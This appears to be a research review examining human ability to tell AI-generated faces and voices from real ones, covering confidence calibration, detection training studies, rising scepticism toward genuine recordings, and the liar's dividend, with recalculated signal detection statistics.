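The data are public, so the comparison is possible, but dividing meta-d′ by d′ would work badly. Many participants had a d′ close to zero, which would produce enormous ratios, and a person who is confidently wrong can have a ratio of 1 because both values are negative. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ avoids both problems. The individual estimates would still be rough, since each participant judged only 100 faces and Rahnev found that most measures of this kind have poor test–retest reliability.

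### Are the worst judges the most confident?

More confident participants called both synthetic faces and photographs human more often, which is an error for synthetic faces but correct for photographs. This explains the two correlations between errors and confidence more simply than a lack of insight does.

Miller and colleagues' averages and test statistics allow rough estimates of how confidence relates to people's answers, if we assume each person was equally confident about both kinds of face. Confidence then correlates at about 0.37 with how often a person answered "human", but only at about 0.17 with their total errors, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a group of this size. Confident people mainly differed in answering "human" more often, which led to errors on synthetic faces because those faces looked so human.

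The worst performers can show a Dunning–Kruger effect without being the most confident. In Zhou and Jenkins's tests of face perception, such as matching identities and reading expressions, low performers overestimated themselves and high performers underestimated themselves. People's estimates also varied less from task to task than their scores did. If everyone gives a similar estimate whatever their skill, the worst performers will overestimate themselves most, even though they are no more confident than anyone else.

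Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.379 between accuracy and self-rated detection ability on portraits that most people could classify. Age may explain part of this correlation, since older participants were much less accurate and may also have rated themselves lower. *Face matching and metacognition*, a study of 220 people matching ordinary faces, found that better performers also had better insight into their own accuracy, so the link between d′ and meta-d′ is not limited to synthetic faces. The claim that the worst judges are the most confident therefore has little support, except for faces that people systematically misread.

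### Insight into faces and voices

Ivory and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each face and voice. They used the area under the type 2 ROC curve instead of meta-d′. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, and the researchers conclude that people have some insight into their judgements of faces but not of voices.

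The reported area for voices looks too low. An area below 0.5 would mean that people were slightly more confident when wrong, but their average confidence rating was 3.83 for right answers about voices and 3.74 for wrong ones. That difference is small but statistically significant, and it should give an area slightly above 0.5. For faces, the averages were 3.83 and 3.51, which fits the reported area of 0.59.

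In either case, most of the difference between faces and voices comes from how well people did the task. An unbiased ideal observer with the group's average d′ (0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices) would have areas of about 0.64 and 0.53. People's confidence about faces was somewhat less informative than it could have been, while their confidence about voices would have been almost uninformative even with perfect insight. The experiment doesn't show that people are worse at monitoring their judgements of voices than of faces.

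Participants also failed to notice how much harder the voices were, and their average confidence was 3.74 for faces and 3.79 for voices. People's confidence on the two tasks was strongly correlated. Both results suggest that the ratings partly measured how confident people generally are.

Dunn and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each face. According to Dolan, the super-recognisers were more likely to be right when they felt confident, while the controls' confidence had no relation to their accuracy. The controls as a group did barely better than chance, which left almost no scope for their confidence to predict their accuracy. The super-recognisers were slightly more accurate, so they had a little more scope. Dunn told Gilbert that people were consistently confident in their ability, even when their performance did not justify it.

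### Why confident mistakes matter more

Miller and colleagues say they measured confidence because people who are sure of their judgement have no reason to check it. Someone who is unsure about a profile picture may search for the name or ask for a video call, and so correct the mistake before it does any harm.

In the example with a d′ of 1.10, suppose the person accepts every answer they are confident about and checks all the others, and that checking always reveals the truth. Out of 100 synthetic items, they judge 29 to be genuine but are confident about only 6 of those, so 6 get through instead of 29.

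If they were confident just as often but their confidence were unrelated to accuracy, 11 would get through. If they read the evidence backwards, with a d′ of −1.10, they would judge 71 items genuine, 33 of them confidently. In all three cases the person checks 61 of the 100 items, so the effort is the same but its usefulness differs.

People may not always check when they feel unsure, and most experiments on synthetic media have not measured whether they do. Chen and Goh cite research on false news in which overconfident people visited untrustworthy websites more often and were less likely to verify information. *Fooling the Mind Twice* suggests that overconfident viewers may be less willing to look for corroboration, though it did not measure this. If overconfidence does discourage checking, training that improves calibration, as Dawel and colleagues' did, could reduce the harm from synthetic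 faces even if people became no better at spotting them.

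## Does training improve judgement or only raise suspicion?

A short course can lead people to catch more synthetic faces simply by making them warier, but they then also raise more false alarms. The hit rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether training has worked. Overall accuracy isn't enough either, as one of the studies below illustrates.

Researchers have trained people to spot synthetic faces in two main ways. The older way is to point out artefacts, such as a misplaced tooth or mismatched earrings. The newer way is to teach people to use overall impressions, such as how well proportioned or memorable a face is. Untrained people notice these qualities but tend to interpret them the wrong way round.

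### Five minutes of looking for flaws

Gray and colleagues' training took about five minutes. Participants saw six StyleGAN3 faces, each with a caption describing what was wrong with it, such as a "middle tooth" or hair that met the skin oddly. They then judged ten practice faces, learning after each one whether they were right, and saw the flawed examples again. In the main test, they judged 80 new StyleGAN3 faces and 80 photographs, one at a time, with up to ten seconds for each.

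The researchers trained 70 ordinary participants, recruited through a paid research platform, and 76 super-recognisers. Another 61 ordinary participants and 63 super-recognisers took the test without training. Because the trained and untrained participants were different people, the study compares groups rather than measuring change in individuals. Ability is unlikely to explain the difference between trained and untrained super-recognisers, since the trained group scored slightly lower on some of the face recognition tests.

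Gray and colleagues report a d′ of −0.066 for the trained ordinary participants, but the sign appears to be wrong. They also report that the trained super-recognisers, with a d′ of 0.738, scored 1.247 standard deviations higher. The standard deviation in the two groups was about 0.54, so the gap was 0.67, which puts the ordinary participants at +0.066. The article's statistics comparing all four groups can also be reproduced only with the positive value. Either value is indistinguishable from zero, but the sign affects the calculation of false alarms.

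Those follow from d′ and c, because the formulas for the two measures can be turned around:

z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c

z(false alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c

For the untrained ordinary participants, with a d′ of −0.49 and a c of +0.34, the first line gives −0.59 and the second −0.10, which correspond to 28% and 46% on the bell curve. The table gives these rates for every group, along with the rates that would be expected if training had moved the threshold by the same amount without changing d′.

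| Group | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | −0.49 | +0.34 | 28% | 46% |
| Ordinary, threshold moved only | −0.49 | 0.00 | 40% | 60% |
| Ordinary, trained | +0.07 | 0.00 | 51% | 49% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | +0.02 | +0.32 | 38% | 37% |
| Super-recognisers, threshold moved only | +0.02 | −0.02 | 51% | 50% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | +0.74 | −0.02 | 65% | 36% |

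These are estimates from group averages. The average hit rates in the article are 31% and 51% for ordinary participants and 41% and 64% for super-recognisers. The estimated hit rates are within three points of these, so the estimated false alarm rates should be about as close.

Training made both groups more suspicious, and it also improved their judgement. Among ordinary participants, hits rose by 23 points and false alarms by about 3. Greater suspicion alone would have raised hits by about 12 points and false alarms by 14. Among super-recognisers, hits rose by 27 points and false alarms did not rise, whereas greater suspicion alone would have raised both by about 13 points.

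The ordinary participants nevertheless ended up guessing. Before training, a typical participant judged 72% of the synthetic faces and 54% of the photographs to be real. Afterwards, they judged about half of each to be real. This was an improvement, because they no longer found the synthetic faces more convincing than real people, but their verdict on a single face was no better than chance.

Some of the effect of training may come from looking longer. Ordinary participants took 3.0 seconds over each face if they were trained and 1.6 if they were not, while super-recognisers took 4.3 and 2.2 seconds. Among trained ordinary participants, the slower ones also had a higher d′ (a correlation of 0.32). The other groups that judged single faces showed no clear relationship, so looking longer probably helps only people who have just learned what to look for.

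### The same training in a pair test

Gray and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants and showed them pairs of faces, so a general tendency to answer "synthetic" couldn't raise the score. Ordinary participants picked out the synthetic face 48% of the time with training and 42% without it. Super-recognisers did so 64% of the time with training and 54% without it.

Training improved performance less with pairs than with single faces. It raised d′ by 0.23 for ordinary participants and 0.39 for super-recognisers, compared with 0.55 and 0.71 in the first experiment. The participants were different, and they practised on one face at a time, which may have prepared them less well for pairs. The larger gains in the first experiment may also partly reflect a change in people's threshold for calling a face synthetic, which shifted a lot. If the evidence varies more for one type of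 face than the other, such a shift changes d′ in a single-face test even when people are no better at telling the two types apart. The pair test is therefore the safer estimate of how much five minutes of artefact training improved judgement.

The type of test also affects whether training seems to help with most faces or only with a few that have glaring flaws. With single faces, ordinary participants' accuracy rose by more than 10 points on 47 of the 80 synthetic images and fell on only 9. Gray and colleagues take this to mean the benefit was widespread. But that count covers only synthetic images, and a more suspicious group would do better on nearly all of them. In the pair test, accuracy rose by more than 10 points on 30 of the 80 images and fell on 28. Only about 60 people judged each image in each condition, so much of the change in both directions is due to chance. The results still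 suggest that training helped ordinary participants with a minority of the faces.

### Courses that mostly raise suspicion

In other experiments, artefact training has mainly shifted the threshold. The clearest case is *AI Synthesised Faces* (McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor, 2025), a preliminary report on tutorials about the flaws in synthetic images. The faces included some from GANs and diffusion models. Trained participants got 62% right and untrained ones 55%, a statistically significant difference. But sensitivity (d′) was 0.34 with training and 0.26 without, a difference that could be due to chance, while the threshold (c) was −0.56 with training and 0.01 without.

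Accuracy can rise by seven points with no clear change in skill if most of the faces in the test are synthetic. Inverting the formulas again gives a hit rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 65% for trained participants, against 55% and 44% for untrained ones. On an even mix of synthetic faces and photographs, both groups would score between 55% and 56%. If two thirds of the faces were synthetic, as they would be with equal numbers from GANs, diffusion models and cameras, the scores would be about 63% and 55%, almost exactly the reported results. The trained participants did better because they answered "synthetic" more often and it was usually right, but they also called nearly two thirds of the real faces synthetic.

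Ivory and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, the first to use the Firefly faces, as showing the same pattern of more scepticism without better classification.

Showing people only fakes predictably makes them suspicious. Chen, Seo and colleagues, in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, compared three courses. The first was a tutorial on artefacts in accessories, skin texture and backgrounds, illustrated only with synthetic faces. In the second, participants looked at three photographs of real people, then pressed a button marked "Deepfake" to see a synthetic face of the same race and gender. They did this eight times without being told what to look for. The third combined the two. Each of the 237 participants judged 32 faces before training, 32 more after the first session and another 32 after the second.

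The table gives the averages across all three courses, with d′ and c worked out from them.

| | Before training | After one session | After two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces caught | 52% | 71% | 70% |
| Photographs called synthetic | 36% | 41% | 43% |
| d′ | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| c | +0.15 | −0.16 | −0.18 |

One session improved judgement and raised suspicion by similar amounts. The second session brought no further improvement, and overall accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.4%. Most of that fall came from the group that studied only artefacts, whose accuracy on photographs dropped from 59% to 54% between the second and third tests.

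The contrast was sharper among people who started above the median. In the artefact group, accuracy on photographs fell from 76% to 62% and then to 54%, while in the other two groups it ended at about 70%. Some of the decline in every group is a statistical effect, because people selected for a good first score will on average do worse the next time, but that would apply equally to all three courses. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated training on artefacts alone can reinforce a tendency to call everything fake, and that people also need to see confirmed photographs.

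Gray and colleagues told participants whether they were right on real and synthetic practice faces, and those participants then showed almost no bias towards either answer. Nightingale and Farid's short tutorial on artefacts improved accuracy by about ten points, and they also gave feedback after every face in the test. Chen and colleagues note that performance in that study didn't improve as the test went on. The feedback may therefore have done more to limit people's suspicion than to teach them new cues.

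Chen and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence from 50%, for a guess, to 100%, so the ratings could be read directly as probabilities. Participants became more sceptical of photographs of real people, and their accuracy on them fell from 64% to 57%, but their confidence in these judgements stayed at about 80% throughout.

Some training hasn't even made people more suspicious. In *Testing human ability to detect 'deepfake' images of human faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) tried three kinds of help. One group saw labelled examples, another read advice about typical flaws, and a third read the advice and got reminders during the test. According to Gray and colleagues, each of these groups got about 60% right, compared with 51% for an untrained group, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

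Results this varied are hard to compare because the courses differ in many ways. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) notes that one-off experiments tend to change both what they teach and how they teach it. Its trial compared written instructions, visual examples, a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how AI makes images. The researchers kept the content and the choice of images constant when they varied the format, and measured judgements of real images as well as fakes.

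### Teaching people what their impressions mean

Miller and colleagues found that people notice the qualities that set synthetic faces apart but misread them. This suggested a different kind of training. In principle, telling people what those qualities mean should be quicker than teaching them to find tiny flaws.

*Researchers help people detect AI faces* (University of Southampton, 2026) describes DISCERN-AI, a course that researchers at the university built around this idea. It takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts. The first covers features that mislead people, who learn that a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face is more likely to be synthetic and a memorable one more likely to be real. The second covers useful signs that people overlook, such as a very polished image. In the third, people learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't distinguish synthetic faces from real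 ones.

*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, by Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, describes four experiments that tested the course with 661 people and faces from StyleGAN2. In the first, participants took a test before and after the course. In the second, some took the course and others did an unrelated task. The last two used a shortened course and tested people again 20 days later. Without the course, participants in every experiment did worse than chance. After it, they consistently did better than chance, including 20 days later.

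The course raised hit rates and also reduced false alarms, which greater suspicion alone could not have reduced. In Southampton's account, Seabrooke, who helped to lead the research, says the course "didn't just make people more sceptical". Of the courses discussed here, this one provides the strongest evidence that training can help people recognise more fakes while mistaking fewer real people for fakes. Trainees may still not have been good at the task, since "above chance" can mean only a few points better than guessing.

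In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the same lesson without stating it. Their 45 participants rated labelled faces, some synthetic and some human, for distinctiveness, memorability, proportions, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers didn't tell them which qualities went with which label, so they had to work that out from experience. Participants took tests before and after training, on faces that the training hadn't included.

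Every participant improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, the team's article for a general audience (Dawel, Mah and colleagues), describes one of the tests, in which participants had to pick out a StyleGAN3 face shown with two photographs. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Participants were right 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, and several came close to 100%.

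News reports about the same research say that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent", a figure that MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* quotes from one of the researchers. Both figures can be right. Accuracy in the three-face test rose from 40% to 80%, which is 40 points, or 100% of its starting value, so "nearly 30 per cent" must refer to something else, most likely another test that the team used. With the usual assumptions, the three-face scores correspond to d′ values of about 0.23 and 1.65. An unbiased person with those d′ values who judged faces one at a time would go from about 55% to 80%, a gain of 25 points. In a pair test, the gain would be about 31 points. A rise of nearly 30 points on a more ordinary test would therefore reflect much the same improvement as a doubling on the three-face test.

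The three-face test, like the pair test, gives no advantage to a suspicious person, so the gain shows better judgement. However, someone who can't tell which faces are synthetic could still notice that one of the three differs from the other two and pick it. This might explain why Dawel and colleagues' untrained participants scored a little above chance with StyleGAN3 faces, while Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants scored below chance. It can't explain the improvement unless training made people better at spotting the odd one out.

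Every wrong answer meant picking a real person as the synthetic one, and these errors fell from 60% of trials to 20%. But the participants knew that exactly one of the three faces was synthetic, so the test can't measure how often a trained person would reject a photograph seen on its own. The training included labelled photographs, which Chen and colleagues' results suggest should help keep people's threshold for calling a face synthetic from falling too far.

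Two checks make the result more credible. Dawel and colleagues ruled out practice as the reason for the improvement by running a control study in which people took the test twice. A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online with new participants and got equally strong results. Participants' confidence was also well calibrated after the training but not before it, as one would expect when d′ rises from near zero.

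The gain is several times larger than the one Gray and colleagues found with StyleGAN3 faces, but the type of training isn't the only difference. Gray and colleagues' course lasted five minutes and gave feedback on ten faces. Dawel and colleagues' participants rated about 100 labelled faces, which took about half an hour according to The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*. Chen and colleagues' participants also picked up cues from examples alone. Of those who saw only photographs and the synthetic faces supposedly made from them, 54% later named at least one artefact covered in the tutorial. An hour of artefact training with many labelled examples might therefore do better than five minutes did. Only an experiment that gave both kinds of training for the same length of time could separate the effect of the impressions from the effect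 of practice.

### How long the gains last and where they apply

The 20-day test of DISCERN-AI is the only evidence here that the effects of training last. Gray and colleagues did no follow-up and say their training can't yet count as a lasting intervention. Dawel and colleagues also list durability as an open question and say they are working to make the training shorter and its benefits longer-lasting.

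The larger uncertainty is whether people who learn to recognise one generator's faces can recognise another's. Both courses that taught people to use overall impressions used StyleGAN faces for training and testing. Dawel and colleagues suggest that these impressions may stay useful for longer than artefacts because they reflect biases built into generative AI. That is a hypothesis about future systems, and the two available sources of evidence support different conclusions.

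Training people to spot faces from one type of image generator could lead them to ignore a useful clue to faces from another. People trained with DISCERN-AI learn to ignore smooth skin, which is good advice for StyleGAN2 faces. But smooth skin was a useful clue to the faces made with Firefly, a diffusion model, in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, and it is common in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, another diffusion model.

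The hypothesis has some support, because people have repeated the mistake they made with StyleGAN2 with at least one newer system. Gauthier's participants seem to have taken the polish of ChatGPT's faces as a sign of a real photograph, and DISCERN-AI teaches the opposite. So part of the course should carry over to newer systems, and part would do harm. The general advice to be wary of perfection may stay useful longer than any list of specific features.

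Chen and colleagues provide some direct evidence on artefacts from two related generators. They trained people only on StyleGAN3 faces but tested them on StyleGAN2 faces as well. Over the whole experiment, participants caught 78% of the StyleGAN3 faces and only 50% of the StyleGAN2 ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skill transferred poorly, but most of that gap existed before the training. The reported averages imply that hits rose from 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3 after the first session, and from 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2. With false alarms included, d′ rose by about 0.40 for StyleGAN3 and 0.45 for StyleGAN2.

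By this measure, the training helped just as much with the generator it didn't cover. The StyleGAN2 faces were harder because Nightingale and Farid had chosen ones without obvious artefacts. However, the two generators are closely related and were trained on the same collection of photographs. The study also had no untrained group, so part of the gain could come from practice with the task. Artefact training looked less effective in McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor's test, which included faces from diffusion models.

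The benefit of artefact training also depends on how noticeable the artefacts are. Gray and colleagues describe two studies of face morphs, which blend photographs of two people so that both can use the same passport. When the morphs still had blurred hair and jawlines, training people to look for these flaws helped. When other researchers removed such flaws and trained people on subtler signs, including smooth skin, the training didn't help. Gray and colleagues expect their own training to help less as generators improve.

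Fraudsters can speed this up. Dawel points out in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that they may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. They could also get around judgements based on overall impressions, though this takes more thought. A fraudster who knew about the training could generate a hundred faces and choose one that was lopsided and easy to remember.

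### Training people to hear synthetic voices

There is less evidence on voices, and it is less encouraging. Ivory and colleagues cite *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) among studies in which examples or advice about artefacts brought little improvement, even though voice generators were much less convincing then than they are now. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which feedback helped listeners only marginally. Players in the detection game that Müller and Choong analysed also improved with feedback.

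Training may help less with cloned voices than with StyleGAN faces. People already perceive a difference between White StyleGAN2 faces and real ones but misinterpret it, so a course could help just by correcting that interpretation. Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely tell clones from real voices (d′ of about 0.1), so training would have to teach them to hear something new or to use something they hear but ignore.

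Training would probably work better with less polished recordings. Barrington and colleagues' listeners reached a d′ of 0.73 with clones and recordings that the researchers hadn't cleaned up, so those clips contained more differences to learn. A voice course modelled on Dawel and colleagues' would have people rate labelled clips for steadiness of pace and emotional flatness, the differences that annotators noticed in *Beyond the Benchmark*. It would need to test listeners on pairs of clips, or measure their false alarm rates on genuine speech, to show that they had not just learned to distrust steady speakers.

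## Are people starting to reject genuine recordings?

Some courses make people more suspicious without making them better at telling real from fake, and news about convincing fakes might have the same effect on people without training. In signal detection terms, this would appear as more false alarms, in which people judge genuine recordings to be fake. Müller and Choong report such a rise in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* and call it a "skepticism shift".

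### A listening game in 2021 and 2026

Two studies used an online game that anyone can play. Players hear one clip at a time, replay it as often as they like, and label it real or fake. The game then shows them the right answer and how a detection program classified the clip. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, analysed 14,912 judgements by 472 players, with synthetic clips from 13 speech systems. Müller and Choong repeated the study with 1,768 players, 35,532 judgements and 138 systems.

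Accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on synthetic clips barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Müller and Choong conclude that players are no worse at hearing artefacts but have become more distrustful of real speech.

The two percentages do not support that conclusion. Players who heard the difference as well as before, but were quicker to say "fake", would have caught more of the synthetic clips. They caught slightly fewer. The false alarm rates are 27.3% and 35.9%, which gives:

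2021: d′ = 0.610 − (−0.604) = 1.21, and c = −½ (0.610 − 0.604) = 0.00

2026: d′ = 0.559 − (−0.361) = 0.92, and c = −½ (0.559 − 0.361) = −0.10

The fall in d′ is equivalent to going from 80% to 74% correct in a pair test. The table compares the observed results with two hypothetical ones.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 73% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 71% | 36% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
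| If only suspicion had grown | 80% | 36% | 1.21 | −0.25 |
| If only sensitivity had fallen | 62% | 27% | 0.92 | +0.14 |

If players had treated genuine speech exactly as they did in 2021 while synthetic clips became harder to tell from it, they would have missed 38% of the synthetic clips instead of 27% (last row). The real players avoided most of that loss by lowering their threshold for calling a clip synthetic, which kept their hit rate about nine points higher than it would have been but reduced their accuracy on genuine speech by about nine points.

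An unbiased listener would have done much the same, because the halfway point between the two humps moves as they get closer together. With a d′ of 0.92 and no bias, a listener would wrongly reject 32% of genuine clips. Lower sensitivity alone therefore accounts for more than half of the rise in false alarms from 27% to 36%, and the rest reflects a small bias towards answering "synthetic".

### What else changed between the two games

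Even that small lean may not reflect a change in public attitudes, because the two games differed in several ways, including their genuine clips. In 2021 these all came from one research collection, ASVspoof 2019, and in 2026 they came from three others. One of these, LJSpeech, consists of a single person reading aloud, and developers have trained many speech generators on it. Players who learned from the feedback that this voice was often synthetic may have started to reject the real reader too. Changing the material can have a large effect. When clones replaced generic voices, Lavan and colleagues' listeners accepted the same genuine recordings less often, and the drop was twice as large as the difference between 2021 and 2026.

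The synthetic clips also changed, which probably explains much of the lost sensitivity. Players in 2026 caught 61.3% of clips from commercial services and 65.9% from autoregressive systems, which build speech piece by piece as a chatbot builds text. They caught 75.4% from sequence-to-sequence systems, an older type. Players did not know which system had made a clip, so the same false alarm rate applies to all three, and the d′ values are about 0.65, 0.77 and 1.05. The gap between new and old systems in the 2026 game is wider than the gap between the two years.

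The nearly constant hit rate means less than it seems to, because the game deliberately plays a system's fakes less often the more often players catch them. Under the 2021 formula, a system caught 55% of the time comes up about six times as often as one caught 95% of the time. The hit rate therefore reflects the mix of fakes the game played, and the game applied the same rule to 13 systems in one year and 138 in the other.

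The mix of synthetic and genuine clips also seems to have been uneven, although the design called for half of each. Overall accuracy in 2026 was 68.7%, closer to the 71.2% for synthetic clips than an even mix would allow, so about 65% of the judgements must have concerned synthetic clips. The number of clips from commercial and autoregressive systems, 8,929, gives the same share. Players who saw the right answer after every clip could have noticed that most were fake and answered "fake" more often. The 2021 percentages are too close together to work out that year's mix.

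The players also differed. They chose to take part, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had played in both years. The earlier analysis included only people who had played at least ten rounds, and the later one included those who had played at least five. The average player judged 32 clips in 2021 and 20 in 2026, so the earlier group had more practice. Players with more practice were more accurate, scoring 67.0% in their first five rounds against 71.0% among those who had played more than 15.

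The baseline is also uncertain. Müller and colleagues wrote in 2021 that people got 80% right in a comparison with one of their detection programs, but the later paper reports 72.8% for the same number of players and rounds. A higher baseline would make the decline larger, but it would not show how much of the decline was in recognizing genuine speech.

Other recent tests found much lower false alarm rates. In *What I See is What I Hear*, 80 people judged 30 videos each in person. Hearing participants wrongly rejected 11.2% of the genuine clips, and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rejected 29.7%. Most of the difference in accuracy between the two groups came from these false alarms. When only the sound of a video was synthetic, deaf participants without cochlear implants lacked the evidence to judge it, but they still called it manipulated 41.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable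 from how often they rejected genuine clips.

In a December 2025 experiment, described below, listeners marked only 3.6% of genuine speech as suspicious. The rate at which people reject genuine recordings ranges from 4% to 36% depending on the material, the task and the audience. To measure a trend, researchers would have to play the same genuine recordings to similar people every few years, alongside the same other clips. Müller and Choong's game comes closest, but its recordings changed.

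### Do warnings make people doubt genuine clips?

Experiments on warnings avoid most of these problems because they compare people who see the same clip at the same time. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, report two such experiments, run online in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor posing as a politician promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine video and half saw a deepfake made with a face-swapping model trained on other footage of the same actor. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers could now manipulate videos convincingly, so that people appeared to say things they had never said.

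Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the genuine video. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but a warning that sharpened judgement would have raised the rating more for the deepfake. Participants could not tell the two versions apart with or without the warning, so it moved their threshold without improving their sensitivity.

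In their second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. They showed it to 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican and so had some reason to find the clip odd. Of those who saw no warning, 24.2% agreed that the video was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who were warned. Warned participants were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to answer "true" when later asked whether Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

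This is good evidence that a warning can make people reject a genuine clip, but weaker evidence about news coverage in general. The warning stood directly above the video, so viewers could reasonably take it as a hint that this particular clip was suspect. Ternovski and colleagues point out that in ordinary life hours or weeks may pass between a news report about deepfakes and the next political video, and that the effect may fade in between. Repeated coverage could also make it stronger. They caution against assuming that every kind of information has this effect.

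Other kinds of information may work better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that short texts and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. This gain is useful only if people did not also reject more genuine clips, as they did after several of the training courses.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, found no overall effect of warnings. They asked 47 American listeners to act as moderators for an invented social media platform and mark any part of a recording that sounded artificial. Each person heard five genuine recordings, five synthetic ones and ten of genuine speech with synthetic passages spliced in.

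The researchers varied three things that might affect trust. Some listeners read that a hostile group was targeting the platform, and others read that they were evaluating a promising new technology. Before each recording, listeners saw either pleasant or unpleasant pictures. A randomly chosen half of the recordings carried a label saying they came from a verified source. None of these reliably affected how much synthetic speech people marked or how they rated the quality of the voices.

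This contradicts Ternovski and colleagues less than it appears to. Their main concern was false alarms on genuine clips, but the statistical model of detection covered only the share of synthetic speech that listeners marked. The margin of error for the hostile story was also about nine percentage points either way, which is wide given that listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech and 29.3% of the spliced passages. All the listeners were already looking for fakes, and Erscoi and Kinnunen think the task itself made everyone suspicious and probably weakened the effect of the stories and labels.

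Listeners did spend about 32 seconds less on a recording labeled "verified source," even though the label gave no information about whether it was genuine. Outside an experiment, a false claim of verification might lead people to stop checking before they discover a fake.

Listeners in Erscoi and Kinnunen's study marked 8.3% of fully synthetic speech as fake and only 3.6% of genuine speech, a d′ of about 0.4. They could therefore hear some difference, although Erscoi and Kinnunen describe detection as below chance. Listeners mostly left the recordings unmarked, with a c of about +1.6. Some of this reluctance comes from the task, since marking a passage took effort and doing nothing counted as accepting it. Likewise, people who scroll past a recording in real life have not rejected it. A forced choice between "real" and "fake" may bring out doubts that people would otherwise never express.

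### The liar's dividend

A general rise in suspicion does harm even when nobody intends it, and it can also help people with something to hide. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this benefit the liar's dividend. As the public learns that video and audio can be faked, a person caught on a genuine recording can more credibly call it a deepfake. They write that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. They also describe a riskier strategy, in which the accused produces altered footage that seems to contradict the accusation.

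A false alarm differs from a liar's dividend, which requires someone to gain from a false denial. In Ternovski and colleagues' experiments, people doubted the Romney clip although Romney had not denied it. The gain from a false denial might come from listeners who now think the recording is synthetic, or from loyal supporters who wanted an excuse to dismiss it. Only the first kind of gain depends on listeners' thresholds for judging a recording synthetic.

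*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the deniability of a genuine recording as the probability a reasonable listener would assign to its being fabricated, which depends on how common the listener believes fabrication to be. If a voter expects ten fabricated recordings for every 100 genuine ones and cannot hear any difference, the voter would put the chance that a given recording is fabricated at 10 in 110, or 9%. A liar who denies a genuine recording can exploit only that much doubt.

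The calculation changes if publishers and cameras start to attach digital signatures that prove where a recording came from. Suppose 80 of the 100 genuine recordings now carry one. A liar can no longer plausibly deny those, but 10 of the 30 unsigned recordings are fabricated, so the deniability of an unsigned recording rises from 9% to 33%. A witness's genuine recording of a crime on an old phone would then be easier to dismiss than before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a penalty for not signing.

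### Politicians who call a true story fake

Several experiments have tested whether such denials work. In the largest set, reported in *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five online studies with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. They then saw either no response from the politician or an invented one dismissing the story as false.

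One version of the statement appealed to uncertainty, on the theme that nobody can know what is true these days. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. The table shows how much each statement raised that index, in standard deviations, compared with no response, in the two studies that used both text and video.

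| | Text, uncertainty | Text, blaming opponents | Video, uncertainty | Video, blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | no significant effect | 0.14 |

Lying about a written story increased support for the politician. In the first study, 44% of people who read the story without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Across the text studies, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people in the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people in the opposing party.

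Only one of the four tests against video found a gain. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to dismiss. They also point out that the politician claimed the video was a deepfake, which is a more demanding claim than saying that a written story is false and misleading. The one gain against video came in the later study, by which time the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. But that study also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and it used a different recruitment platform.

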